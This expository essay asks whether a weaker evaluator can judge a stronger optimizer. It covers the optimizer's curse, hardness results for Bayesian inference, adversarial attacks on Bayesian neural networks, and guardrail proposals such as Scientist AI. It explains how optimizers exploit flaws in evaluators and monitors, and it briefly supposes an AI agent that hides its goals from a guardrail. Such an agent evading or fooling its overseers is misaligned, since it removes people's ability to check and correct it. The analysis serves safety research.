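# Can an evaluator with limited computing power judge the output of a stronger optimizer?

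## The question and the concepts it needs

An evaluator is a person or program that assigns a score or a probability to options. An optimizer searches for options that the evaluator scores highly. In drug research, for instance, one program may predict from a molecule's structure how active it will be against a disease, while another generates molecules and keeps the ones with the best predictions. A laboratory then makes the molecule with the highest predicted activity and measures its actual activity.

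The winner often does worse than its score. The predicting program may have lacked a relevant fact, or it may have had all the relevant facts but not enough time to compute what they implied. An optimizer with more computing power than the evaluator can exploit such a failure by finding options that the evaluator misjudges. Statisticians, cryptographers and machine-learning theorists have each studied when this can happen and what the evaluator can do about it. The simplest way for a score to be misleading, however, doesn't require a clever optimizer.

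### What selection does to a score

Suppose that the predicted activities are right on average, with errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of standard deviation 1, and that every candidate molecule is truly worth zero. A molecule picked in advance then has an expected score of zero. The highest-scoring of several has a positive expected score, because picking the highest score here means picking the highest error. This overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates. Among three, the winner's expected score is 0.85. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected largest of n normal draws as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and 4.9 for a million. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*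 (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 6.09 for a billion.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They attributed the disappointment to selection rather than to bias in the estimates, and proposed Bayesian adjustment to correct it.

Suppose the true values also vary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have variance σ². This distribution of true values is the evaluator's prior, its probabilities before it sees any scores. By Bayes' rule, a molecule with raw score x has an expected value of x/(1 + σ²), so the evaluator should adjust every score by dividing it by 1 + σ². With σ = 1, this halves each score. The best raw score among a thousand candidates then averages about 4.6 (3.24 times √2, since values and errors both add spread), and the winner's true value averages half of that, 2.3. For a million candidates the figures are 6.9 and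 3.4, so halving is still correct. The size of the adjustment does not depend on how many candidates the optimizer went through.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, simulated the drug-screening case with ten compounds per run and σ² = 4, so the correct factor was 1/5. In 500 runs Senn drew one compound at random, and in another 500 took the one with the highest observed activity. The selected compounds had higher readings, but the slope relating true activity to observed activity was 0.20 for them and 0.19 for the random compounds, so a given reading implied about the same true activity in both groups.

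### Why search does not mislead an exact Bayesian on average

The result holds for many distributions besides the normal. D is all the evidence the evaluator has, and V(a) is the true value of option a. An exact Bayesian evaluator scores option a as s(a) = E[V(a) | D], its expected value under the posterior (the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns given the evidence). The optimizer can choose an option A by any rule that uses only D and random numbers R, which carry no information about the values beyond D.

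1. Given D and R, the choice A is one definite option a, so E[V(A) | D, R] = E[V(a) | D, R].
2. R adds nothing to D as evidence about values, so E[V(a) | D, R] = E[V(a) | D] = s(a).
3. Averaging over D and R gives E[V(A)] = E[s(A)].

The chosen option is worth, on average, exactly its score. This holds for any rule the optimizer uses, even if it examines every possible molecule or runs a search that no physical computer could finish. Some choices are still worth less than their scores, but choices worth more balance these shortfalls. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this result in 1994. According to Senn, Dawid saw nothing illogical in it but thought that Bayesians who disliked the conclusion should examine their priors carefully.

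They have reason to, because the averages in the derivation run over the evaluator's own prior, and a different prior gives different scores. In one of Senn's examples, a compound has an observed activity of 3, the others tested alongside it average 1, and σ² is 1/2. An evaluator that treats the compounds as unrelated estimates the true activity at 2. One that takes all hundred compounds to be chemical relatives with the same true activity estimates it at about 1.0. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes the immunity to selection as an artifact of priors that treat the quantities as independent. That seems right about the simple rule, in which only a compound's own reading matters. But the three lines above do not need independence, because D already contains the readings of all the other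 compounds.

They do need the prior to be correct. This is the main objection in Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which argues that an evaluator can be unbiased according to its own beliefs and still make systematic errors that an outsider could point out.

### Missing information and missing computation

Even with a correct prior, the guarantee can fail in two quite different ways.

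The optimizer may know something that the evaluator does not. For example, a supplier might offer compounds that the evaluator, on the public evidence, rates as having an even chance of working. If the supplier has tested them privately and offers only the failures, every offer gets a score of 50% and none of the offered compounds works. The derivation then fails at its second line, because the supplier's choice depends on test results that lie outside D and carry information about the values. Filtered data cause a related problem. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) considers data that reach the analyst only if they fall within a certain set. The usual practice is to make no adjustment for this, and the paper examines an alternative that builds the filter into the posterior. In both cases, more evidence or a better model of where the evidence came from would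 help, but more computing power would not.

The other failure is that the evaluator's number may not equal E[V(a) | D]. The evidence determines this expectation, but the evaluator can't compute it, so it uses an approximate posterior that it can compute.

Suppose a third party multiplies two secret primes, publishes the 617-digit product N and destroys the primes. A ticket printed with N pays one dollar if the smaller prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and nothing if it leaves remainder 3, the only other possibility for an odd number. N has only one pair of prime factors, so N determines the answer, and the exact posterior probability that the ticket pays is either 0 or 1. An evaluator that cannot factor such numbers can do no better than price each ticket at about 50 cents. An optimizer that can factor them will sell only the worthless tickets, and the evaluator will lose about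 50 cents on each. The evaluator also lost money to the supplier with the private tests, but in that case it lacked information that the supplier had, while here the ticket contains all the information it needs.

It is now an open question how much computation factoring requires. A product of 617 digits has 2,048 bits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that a September 2026 run, which used Anthropic's Claude model to adapt existing software, factored a single 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of graphics-processor time. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said that the newer "post-quantum" standards of the US standards agency NIST are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces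 advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, to assume that the weaknesses affect anything that uses RSA, the encryption system that relies on factoring. The ticket example therefore describes what published methods could do up to the date of the announcement. If factoring turns out to be easy, a puzzle taken from the post-quantum standards can replace it without changing the logic of the example.

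### A rare flaw and a directed search

Shrinking the scores corrected for the effect of selection because the errors were well behaved for every molecule. In a modified version of the drug example, a quirk in the predicting program's formulas adds 100 to the score of one molecule in a billion, for reasons unrelated to the molecule's activity. There are 10³⁰ possible molecules, so many have flawed scores, but they are very thinly spread.

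A test on a million random molecules has about one chance in a thousand of including a flawed one, so it will almost certainly show normal errors and confirm that halving the scores is the right correction. An optimizer that samples at random is also unlikely to find a flawed molecule. But an optimizer that has the formulas can calculate which small change to a molecule would raise the score fastest, make that change, and repeat. If these changes lead to a flawed molecule, its score will be around 100 and its corrected score around 50, but its true value will be zero on average.

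An evaluator that suspects such flaws can include them in its model of the errors. A score of 100 is so improbable for an ordinary molecule that the evaluator, using Bayes' rule, attributes it almost entirely to the flaw and lowers its estimate of the molecule's value to about zero. This correction works for large flaws but can fail for smaller ones. Suppose the quirk adds only 8, which is still more than the 6.9 that a random search through a million molecules would reach. Among randomly drawn molecules that score 8, ordinary ones outnumber flawed ones by roughly 110 to 1. The evaluator therefore still estimates a value close to 4, even though it uses the correct odds of a flaw, while an optimizer that goes straight to the flawed molecules delivers a value of zero every time.

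This is consistent with the derivation. The evaluator has the formulas that determine which molecules trigger the quirk, so an exact posterior would value each flawed molecule at zero. The figure of 4 comes from treating the flaw's location as random when the evidence already determines it, much as N determines its factors. A long record of accurate scores would not have helped either. Demski makes the general point that learning from past errors corrects the kinds of score an evaluator meets often, while extreme scores that it has rarely met remain a worry.

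### The vocabulary of hard problems

Whether an evaluator could find its own flaws before the optimizer does depends on how hard they are to find. Complexity theory and cryptography have exact terms for this difficulty.

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps. Factoring an n-bit number by trying every possible divisor is not efficient, because it can take about 2^(n/2) divisions, so adding two bits doubles the work. Since the definition concerns only how running time grows, a proof that no efficient algorithm exists for a problem does not determine how long any particular instance, such as one of 2,048 bits, would take.

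A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed power c. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. This definition is useful because an efficient algorithm can make only polynomially many attempts, and if each has a negligible chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeds is still negligible.

A *one-way function* is a function f that is efficient to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes has long been the textbook candidate. The definition requires inversion to be hard on typical inputs, which is a stronger demand than being hard on a few unusual ones. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem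 (whether every problem whose solutions are efficient to check is also efficient to solve). Theorems in this field therefore rest on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that a particular problem has no efficient algorithm.

Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other. A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes a sample and outputs 0 or 1. If X is drawn from one distribution and Y from the other, the difference between Pr[T(X) = 1] and Pr[T(Y) = 1] must be negligible for every efficient distinguisher T.

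The two distributions can still be almost completely different. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string. From a 256-bit seed it can produce at most 2^256 different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 strings that are a million bits long. A computer without limits could try every seed and recognise the generator's output almost without error, but if the generator is secure, an efficient algorithm does barely better than random guessing. If an evaluator's good options come from one such distribution and its bad options from the other, each sample contains enough information to classify it, but the evaluator cannot extract that information in time.

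The last concept is access. Someone with *black-box* access to a model can submit inputs and read the answers. Someone with *white-box* access has the model's full description, including the weights, which are the numerical parameters that training sets in a neural network. The optimizer that followed the formulas uphill to a flawed molecule needed either white-box access or a great many black-box queries to estimate the slopes. The distinction matters just as much for an inspector who must decide whether an outside supplier's model contains a flaw.

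### Four answers

Some researchers argue that the remedy is better Bayesian inference, because an optimizer without private information can exploit only the gap between the evaluator's approximate posterior and the exact one. But proofs in cryptography and complexity theory show that, under hardness assumptions, no efficient evaluator can close this gap for some problems. Researchers working on multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability seek a weaker guarantee. They choose a class of tests in advance and ensure that the evaluator's probabilities pass every test in it. Others look for defences that don't require anyone to foresee the bad input, such as discounting every option found by a strong search, or checking and repairing a model's answers without locating its flaw.

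## The view that more accurate Bayesian inference is the remedy

On this view, the evaluator should try to bring its approximate posterior closer to the exact one. The drug example shows how much this might achieve. The quirk that added 8 to the score of one molecule in a billion belonged to a single set of formulas. Many other sets would fit the laboratory's measurements equally well, and a Bayesian evaluator averages the predictions of all of them. Suppose there are a hundred equally probable sets, each with its own quirk of the same size and rarity, and the quirks occur independently. Among 10³⁰ molecules, about four will have four quirks, and almost certainly none will have five. Even a perfect search can therefore raise the average score by only 4 × 8/100, or 0.32, from the quirks.

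That calculation depends heavily on independence. If all hundred sets of formulas share the same quirk, averaging leaves the error at 8.

### An idealised network with no adversarial examples

Much of the early work on this view concerned image classifiers, because they are easy to attack. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The attacker typically follows the slope of the model's error uphill, much as the optimizer did with the molecules. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over weights, rather than an ordinary network's single set, and averages the predictions of all the networks in that distribution.

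Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised network of this kind cannot be fooled. They considered two classes and counted a prediction as confident if it gave one class a probability above 1 − ε, where ε might be 0.1. An input is adversarial, in their definition, if the network is confident about it even though it lies far from all the training data, or if a small alteration flips one confident prediction into the opposite one. They assumed two conditions:

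1. The network fits every training example perfectly, and its architecture ignores every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged. If shifting an image doesn't change its label, for instance, one training image stands in for all its shifted copies.
2. Away from the training examples and their copies, the network is uncertain. More exactly, the mutual information between the weights and the label (how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the label) exceeds the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

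The proof considers two cases. The network's output changes continuously, so around each training example there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside the balls, the second condition applies. The entropy of a prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the predicted probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε, and the prediction is not confident. These cases cover every input, so none is adversarial.

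The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledged that they had not shown such a network exists, and that it is very hard to list the transformations that leave the labels of real images unchanged. Their theorem is more useful as a target, since it gives the property an inference method has to approximate.

Gal and Smith also tested two methods of approximate Bayesian inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights that follow the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, but it is too slow for large networks. On artificial images of digits, an attack changed the predicted label of 14% of the images for a network sampled with HMC, while random noise of the same size changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and the noise 3%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, needs much less computation but left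 "holes" far from the data where the network was still confident, and Gal and Smith built an attack that finds them. They concluded that the field needed better inference.

### Slopes that cancel

An attacker raises a network's error by following its slope. Images of digits fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel arrangements, and if a network is accurate everywhere on that surface, its error has no slope along it. The attacker can then gain only by moving off the surface, where the training data do not determine how the network behaves. In 2020 Carbone and colleagues proved that for every infinitely wide network that fits the data and slopes one way off the surface, another fits equally well and slopes the opposite way. They conjectured that averaging over the posterior would cancel the two slopes.

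Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved the cancellation for flat surfaces (linear subspaces). An infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model. In one simple case, its average prediction at an input x is

m(x) = Σ cᵢ g(x·xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, g is a fixed function and the coefficients cᵢ do not depend on x. The slope of m in a direction v is Σ cᵢ g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ). If v is perpendicular to the subspace that contains the data, every v·xᵢ is zero, and so is the slope. Individual networks drawn from the posterior can still slope steeply. This part of the result holds for any amount of data. Infinite data are needed to make the network accurate everywhere on the surface, which removes the slope along it.

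The theorem requires the true posterior, infinite width and a flat surface, and it covers only attackers who use slopes. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tested attacks that don't use slopes, including a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate alterations and keeps the most damaging. These attacks found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that slope-following attacks had left correctly classified, and the genetic algorithm was particularly effective against networks sampled with HMC. So these networks still had bad inputs, which the slope-following attacks missed because the slopes vanished.

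### The 2024 test

By then many papers treated the robustness of Bayesian networks as established. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested it with four inference methods: HMC, dropout, and two variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior (one over the weights, the other over the functions the network computes). They used three standard image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The attacker had white-box access and took 40 gradient steps to increase the error of the averaged prediction, estimating each gradient from ten posterior samples.

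The table below gives accuracy, in per cent, before and after the attack. The first two columns are for a small four-layer network and the third is for a larger one.

| Inference method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | not run |
| Dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
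| Variational, over functions | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

The attack cut HMC's accuracy on MNIST from about 96% (reported in an appendix) to below 1%, while random guessing would score 10%. Averaging over the posterior gave no visible protection. The sampled networks' errors must have overlapped a good deal, since a single altered image could defeat their average. The hundred sets of formulas in the drug example had no such overlap.

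The second task was to detect attacked images by rejecting the ones the network was most uncertain about. Half the test images were clean and half attacked. The score averages accuracy over all rejection rates, so a perfect detector gets 87.5%, a random one gets 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first gets 12.5%. The strongest attack also lowered the network's uncertainty. Against this attack, HMC scored 60% on MNIST and the other methods scored between 18% and 27%. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41% and the others between 24% and 29%.

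In the third task, the network had to reject images of the wrong kind, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. When the attacker altered the clothing images to lower the network's uncertainty, HMC scored 47% and the others scored between 15% and 20%.

These gaps are the study's best evidence that better inference helps. HMC is the closest of the four approximations to exact Bayesian inference, and its uncertainty estimates stayed the most reliable, as we would expect if the view were right. But even they ended up close to chance.

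Feng and colleagues also worked out why earlier studies had reported robustness. They checked the public code of four papers: the two on cancelling slopes, a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal on detecting attacks with dropout, and a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a modified training method. The code for all four contained the same mistake. Standard attack software applies softmax, a function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, but Bayesian networks already output probabilities. Applying softmax a second time flattens them and weakens the attack.

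There were other errors. In the code for the cancellation papers, the attack averaged the slopes of the individual networks instead of taking the slope of the averaged prediction, and numerical overflow set many slopes to zero. Fixing the errors lowered the accuracy of HMC networks under a 40-step attack from the reported 97% to 2%. In the detection study, a mistake in clipping the pixel values made the noisy comparison images nearly identical to one another, which made the detector look much better than it was.

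In a later version of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues report lower figures, with attacks failing on 86% of MNIST images for an HMC network and 33% for an ordinary one. These attacks were allowed to alter images only a third as much as those in the 2024 test, so the results are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller alterations and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

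### What a failed posterior proves

The 2024 results refute the claim that the posteriors people actually compute are inherently robust. They don't refute the theorem about cancelling slopes, which Feng and colleagues say they do not contest. They also don't settle how an exact posterior would perform. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters. According to the appendix, the MNIST run used 10,000 training images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample. HMC is exact only in the limit of a long run, and one this short may have explored just a small region of the posterior.

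A common prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution, largely for convenience. It does not directly encode the fact that a faint change to a picture of a 3 leaves it a 3. Even an exact posterior computed from this prior could give high probability to a wrong answer without contradicting any theorem, because the guarantee holds on average over the evaluator's own prior.

Defenders of the claim about ideal inference can blame any failure on poor inference or a poor prior. Experiments can therefore hardly refute the claim, but for the same reason it predicts little about systems that anyone can build. The prediction worth testing is that failures shrink as inference improves, and fast enough to matter against a strong optimizer. In the 2024 test, this prediction held partly for the uncertainty estimates but not for accuracy. Experiments with Bayesian and ensemble reward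 models, which score the outputs of language models, test the same prediction on larger systems.

### A bound on harm that needs only a rough prior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that an evaluator can bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm without having exactly the right prior. The evaluator has a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true, and it only needs to have given the true theory a prior probability p greater than zero.

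1. As evidence arrives, bad luck can lower the posterior probability of the true theory. But with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δp. (When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior probability does not grow on average. It starts at 1/p, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ.)
2. Let w be the current posterior probability of the true theory and h the probability of harm according to it. Since w is at least δp, h is at most wh/(δp).
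3. The evaluator doesn't know which theory is true, so it computes wh for every theory and takes the largest. Dividing this by δp gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

The bound holds at all times and for all actions at once, so it applies no matter how an optimizer chose the action, whereas the guarantee for exact Bayesian scores holds only on average.

This method requires extreme caution. If p is one in a thousand and δ is 5%, the last step multiplies by 20,000. To certify that an action has less than a 1% chance of causing harm, the evaluator must find that wh is below 5 in 10 million for every theory on its list. The evaluator must also search for the largest wh, and with limited computing power it may miss the theory that produces it.

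### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version of the view, a research plan for a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities and pursue no goals. Its world model would generate theories of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probability. A theory's prior probability would halve for every extra bit needed to write it down. A second neural network, the "inference machine", would then estimate the probability of any answer to any question, averaged over the theories. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

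The system could be used as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the system would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The reason for averaging is the same as in the drug example. Ordinary training can settle on one of several equally good explanations, and an optimizer that plans against the resulting model finds what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", which exist only in the model.

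They expect the system to become more accurate with more computing power. Its training objective has a single optimum, the exact posterior probability, and the inference machine can learn from examples that the world model generates, so its accuracy depends on computing power rather than on the supply of data. This argument describes what happens as computing power grows without bound. They note that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

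With finite computing power, the system would make errors, some easier to handle than others. If it has a theory roughly right but some details wrong, it can estimate its own error, which Bengio and colleagues call "computational uncertainty", and the guardrail can apply a stricter threshold. But training may also miss a good theory entirely. Bengio and colleagues compare finding every good theory to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where one can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Their partial remedy is to supply every theory that human scientists have already proposed. An action that is harmful only according to a missing theory could still look safe, and the error estimate would not reflect the danger.

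Approximate inference also favours theories that take little computation to use. It tends to underestimate how well more computationally demanding theories fit the data, which lowers their posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues regard this as normal scientific practice, since chemists use chemical approximations where quantum mechanics would be too laborious. This bias seems less harmless when an optimizer can search for cases where the approximation fails.

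Their main defence against such an optimizer is to use extra computation on the question at hand. The guardrail would generate explanations chosen to reduce its uncertainty about the proposed action, revise its estimate on the spot, and reject questions whose premises are nearly impossible. This gives the evaluator one advantage, because it can concentrate on a single action while the optimizer had to search through many.

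Even so, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so the evaluator would not be weaker than the optimizer. They also say that more research is needed to establish whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

The ticket whose payout depends on the factors of a 617-digit number shows why the requirement is needed. A guardrail that gets halfway through the best published factoring method still can't predict the payout better than chance, so it still prices the ticket at 50 cents. Accuracy that eventually improves with more computing power may not improve at all within the evaluator's limits. For some problems, under hardness assumptions, no efficient evaluator ever becomes accurate.

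## Why no efficient evaluator can compute the right posterior

Computer scientists first met this obstacle in Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent uncertain knowledge. In these diagrams, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into it. A medical network might have arrows from diseases to symptoms. Once a doctor enters the observed symptoms, the tables and Bayes' rule determine the probability of each disease, so an evaluator with the network and the symptoms has all the information it needs. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing such probabilities is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently.

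### A formula written as a network

Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and ask whether any choice of true and false for x, y and z satisfies it. The network consists of:

1. The variables x, y and z, which have no parents and are each true with probability 1/2.
2. One variable for each of the three bracketed clauses. Its parents are the two variables in the clause, and its table contains only zeros and ones, so that it is true exactly when the clause holds.
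3. Two variables that join the clauses. The first is true when the first two clauses hold. The second, T, is true when the first is true and the third clause holds as well.

T is true when only y is true and when only y is false. These are two of the eight equally probable settings of x, y and z, so Pr[T = true] is 2/8. For a formula with n variables, this probability is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^n. The size of the network grows only in proportion to the size of the formula.

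An algorithm that computes Pr[T = true] exactly therefore decides whether the formula has a satisfying setting, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Multiplying that probability by 2^n also gives the number of satisfying settings. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting them, which appears to be much harder than finding one.

An approximate answer might be good enough, and Pr[T = true] is easy to approximate. If we set x, y and z by coin flips a thousand times, the share of runs in which T is true will typically fall within about 1.4 percentage points of 25%. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating a posterior probability, which is conditioned on evidence, is NP-hard even if the estimate may be off by anything less than one half. An evaluator that could produce such estimates could solve the puzzle as follows.

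1. Enter T = true as evidence and estimate the probability that x is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying setting has x true. If the estimate is lower, some satisfying setting has x false.
2. Fix x at that value and do the same for the next variable, until all n have values.
3. Check the result against the formula. If the formula has a satisfying setting, the procedure has found one.

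Coin flips no longer help, because we can use only the runs in which T comes out true. With 100 variables and one satisfying setting, that is about one run in 10³⁰. According to *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), even one observed variable makes approximation NP-hard if the tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

### Structure that makes inference tractable

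Practitioners can reply that real networks are not logic puzzles in disguise, and for several kinds of network they have a point.

If a network has no loops, so that at most one path joins any two variables (ignoring the direction of the arrows), Judea Pearl's algorithm computes posteriors efficiently by passing messages along the arrows. *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1990) studies a way to use it on networks with loops. The evaluator picks a set of variables whose values, once fixed, break every loop. It runs Pearl's algorithm for each combination of those values and takes a weighted average of the results. Fixing ten two-valued variables requires 1,024 runs, which is manageable, but fixing a hundred would require about 10³⁰. In the small network above, at least three variables must be fixed, so the method makes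 eight runs and does no better than trying every setting. Finding the best set of variables to fix is itself NP-hard, although the paper gives a fast method that finds small sets.

Posteriors in networks with loops are also easier to estimate when no probability in the tables is close to 0 or 1 and there are few observations. For such networks, Dagum and Luby developed a weighted simulation method that provably gives good estimates in polynomial time.

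Cooper's theorem rules out only an efficient method that works on every network, so a hospital or a drug laboratory may well be able to compute its posteriors.

### Hard questions whose answers the asker knows

An optimizer trying to exploit the evaluator would look for networks without these helpful structures, but NP-hardness is little help in finding them. Impagliazzo and Levin's *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (1990) points out that the hardest instances of an NP-complete problem may be extremely rare, and that many such problems have algorithms that are fast on average. Liu and Pass's *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) gives the example of random formulas with three variables per clause and 1,000 times as many clauses as variables. Almost none of these formulas can be satisfied, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is almost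 always right.

The optimizer also has to know the answer, or it can't tell which side of a bet to take. It could pick a secret setting of the variables, generate random three-variable clauses, and keep the ones that the setting satisfies. But with enough clauses, anyone can recover the setting by counting how often each variable appears with and without a "not". There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause with three given variables, and the secret setting excludes only the one in which all three terms are false. In the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that the setting makes true and three times in the other form.

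The optimizer needs a one-way function f. It draws a random string r, publishes f(r) and keeps r. Liu and Pass credit Russell Impagliazzo with observing that one-way functions exist exactly when there is an efficient way to generate hard problems together with their solutions. Learning theory has a similar division between worst-case and average-case assumptions. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP yield hardness results for learners that must state their hypotheses in a prescribed form. Showing that a function is unpredictable for every efficient learner requires the stronger, average-case assumptions of cryptography.

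### Sampling from the posterior means inverting a function

Many Bayesian methods never compute a probability directly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for instance, draws samples from the posterior. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an overview by the Princeton machine-learning group LIPS, notes that under reasonable assumptions, some distributions can be sampled efficiently even though no efficient algorithm computes their probabilities. The average-case result also rules out sampling as a way around the problem.

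1. The evaluator's prior for r gives each n-bit string the same probability, 2^(−n).
2. It sees y = f(r). For a candidate string q, the probability of this evidence is 1 if f(q) = y and 0 otherwise.
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is therefore spread evenly over the strings that f maps to y, and every other string has probability zero.
4. Any sample from the posterior is a string that f maps to y. Drawing one inverts f.

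If f is one-way, an efficient algorithm succeeds at this with only negligible probability. So its output distribution is, on average, almost as far from the posterior as two distributions can be.

Impagliazzo and Levin also proved the converse. Without one-way functions, every efficient f has an efficient inverter that succeeds on most inputs. But that inverter might always return the same string, even when the posterior gives equal weight to a thousand. Hashing, which scrambles a string into a short label, fixes this. If about 2^k strings map to y, the evaluator picks a random k-bit label and uses the inverter to find a string that both maps to y and has that label. Usually only about one string qualifies, so the random label largely determines which string the inverter returns. The evaluator doesn't know k, but it can try every value from 1 to n.

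With this technique, an evaluator could estimate the probability of almost any output of an efficient random process to within a factor of 1 + ε. Impagliazzo and Levin then applied it to a universal machine, which reads random bits as a program and runs that program for up to T steps. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. To predict the next bit after x, the evaluator compares M(x0) with M(x1). A process with a program of k bits gets a weight of at least roughly 2^(−k), so the prior halves with each extra bit, as in the plan for Scientist AI. Impagliazzo and Levin called predicting sequences from unknown sources in this way *universal extrapolation*, and concluded that it is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. A machine that efficiently matched this posterior for every such source would therefore also break every one-way function.

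Their paper left the details of the proofs for a later version. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied the missing algorithm and its analysis. Cryptographers now use the theorem routinely. For example, *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one-way functions do not exist, uses universal extrapolation to recover random bits that could have produced a given string, and derives a contradiction.

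### More data, the source code, or an easier task

More observations don't remove the obstacle. Suppose an unknown s-bit program generates a sequence, and the evaluator wants predictions within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) recounts that, with unlimited computing time, about s/(ε²δ) observations suffice, up to a constant factor. For a 1,000-bit program and ε = δ = 0.1, that is on the order of a million. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor succeeds for all such programs, even with polynomially many observations and a constant allowance for error. Hiroka and colleagues prove a similar result for quantum computers, assuming the existence of "one-way puzzles", which an efficient quantum algorithm can generate with their answers but none can solve.

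Knowing exactly how the data are generated does not help either. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, consider an evaluator that has the full code of a program that generates pairs of an example x and a label b. The evaluator must predict b from x nearly as well as an exact Bayesian would. Running the program is easy, but it makes x and b from the same random bits, so predicting b from x generally requires working back to those bits. They show that efficient prediction is always possible exactly when a weaker form of one-way function does not exist. This weaker form may depend on a public string and needs to resist inversion only for some of those strings. The existence of ordinary one-way functions is a stronger condition, so it also makes the task infeasible.

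The evaluator could instead settle for labels that are right slightly more often than chance on uniformly random examples, and be allowed to ask about any example it likes. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper proves that even this is possible for typical functions from every efficient source only if one-way functions do not exist. Several much more ambitious kinds of average-case learning are possible under exactly the same condition, so in this setting either all of these tasks are possible or none are.

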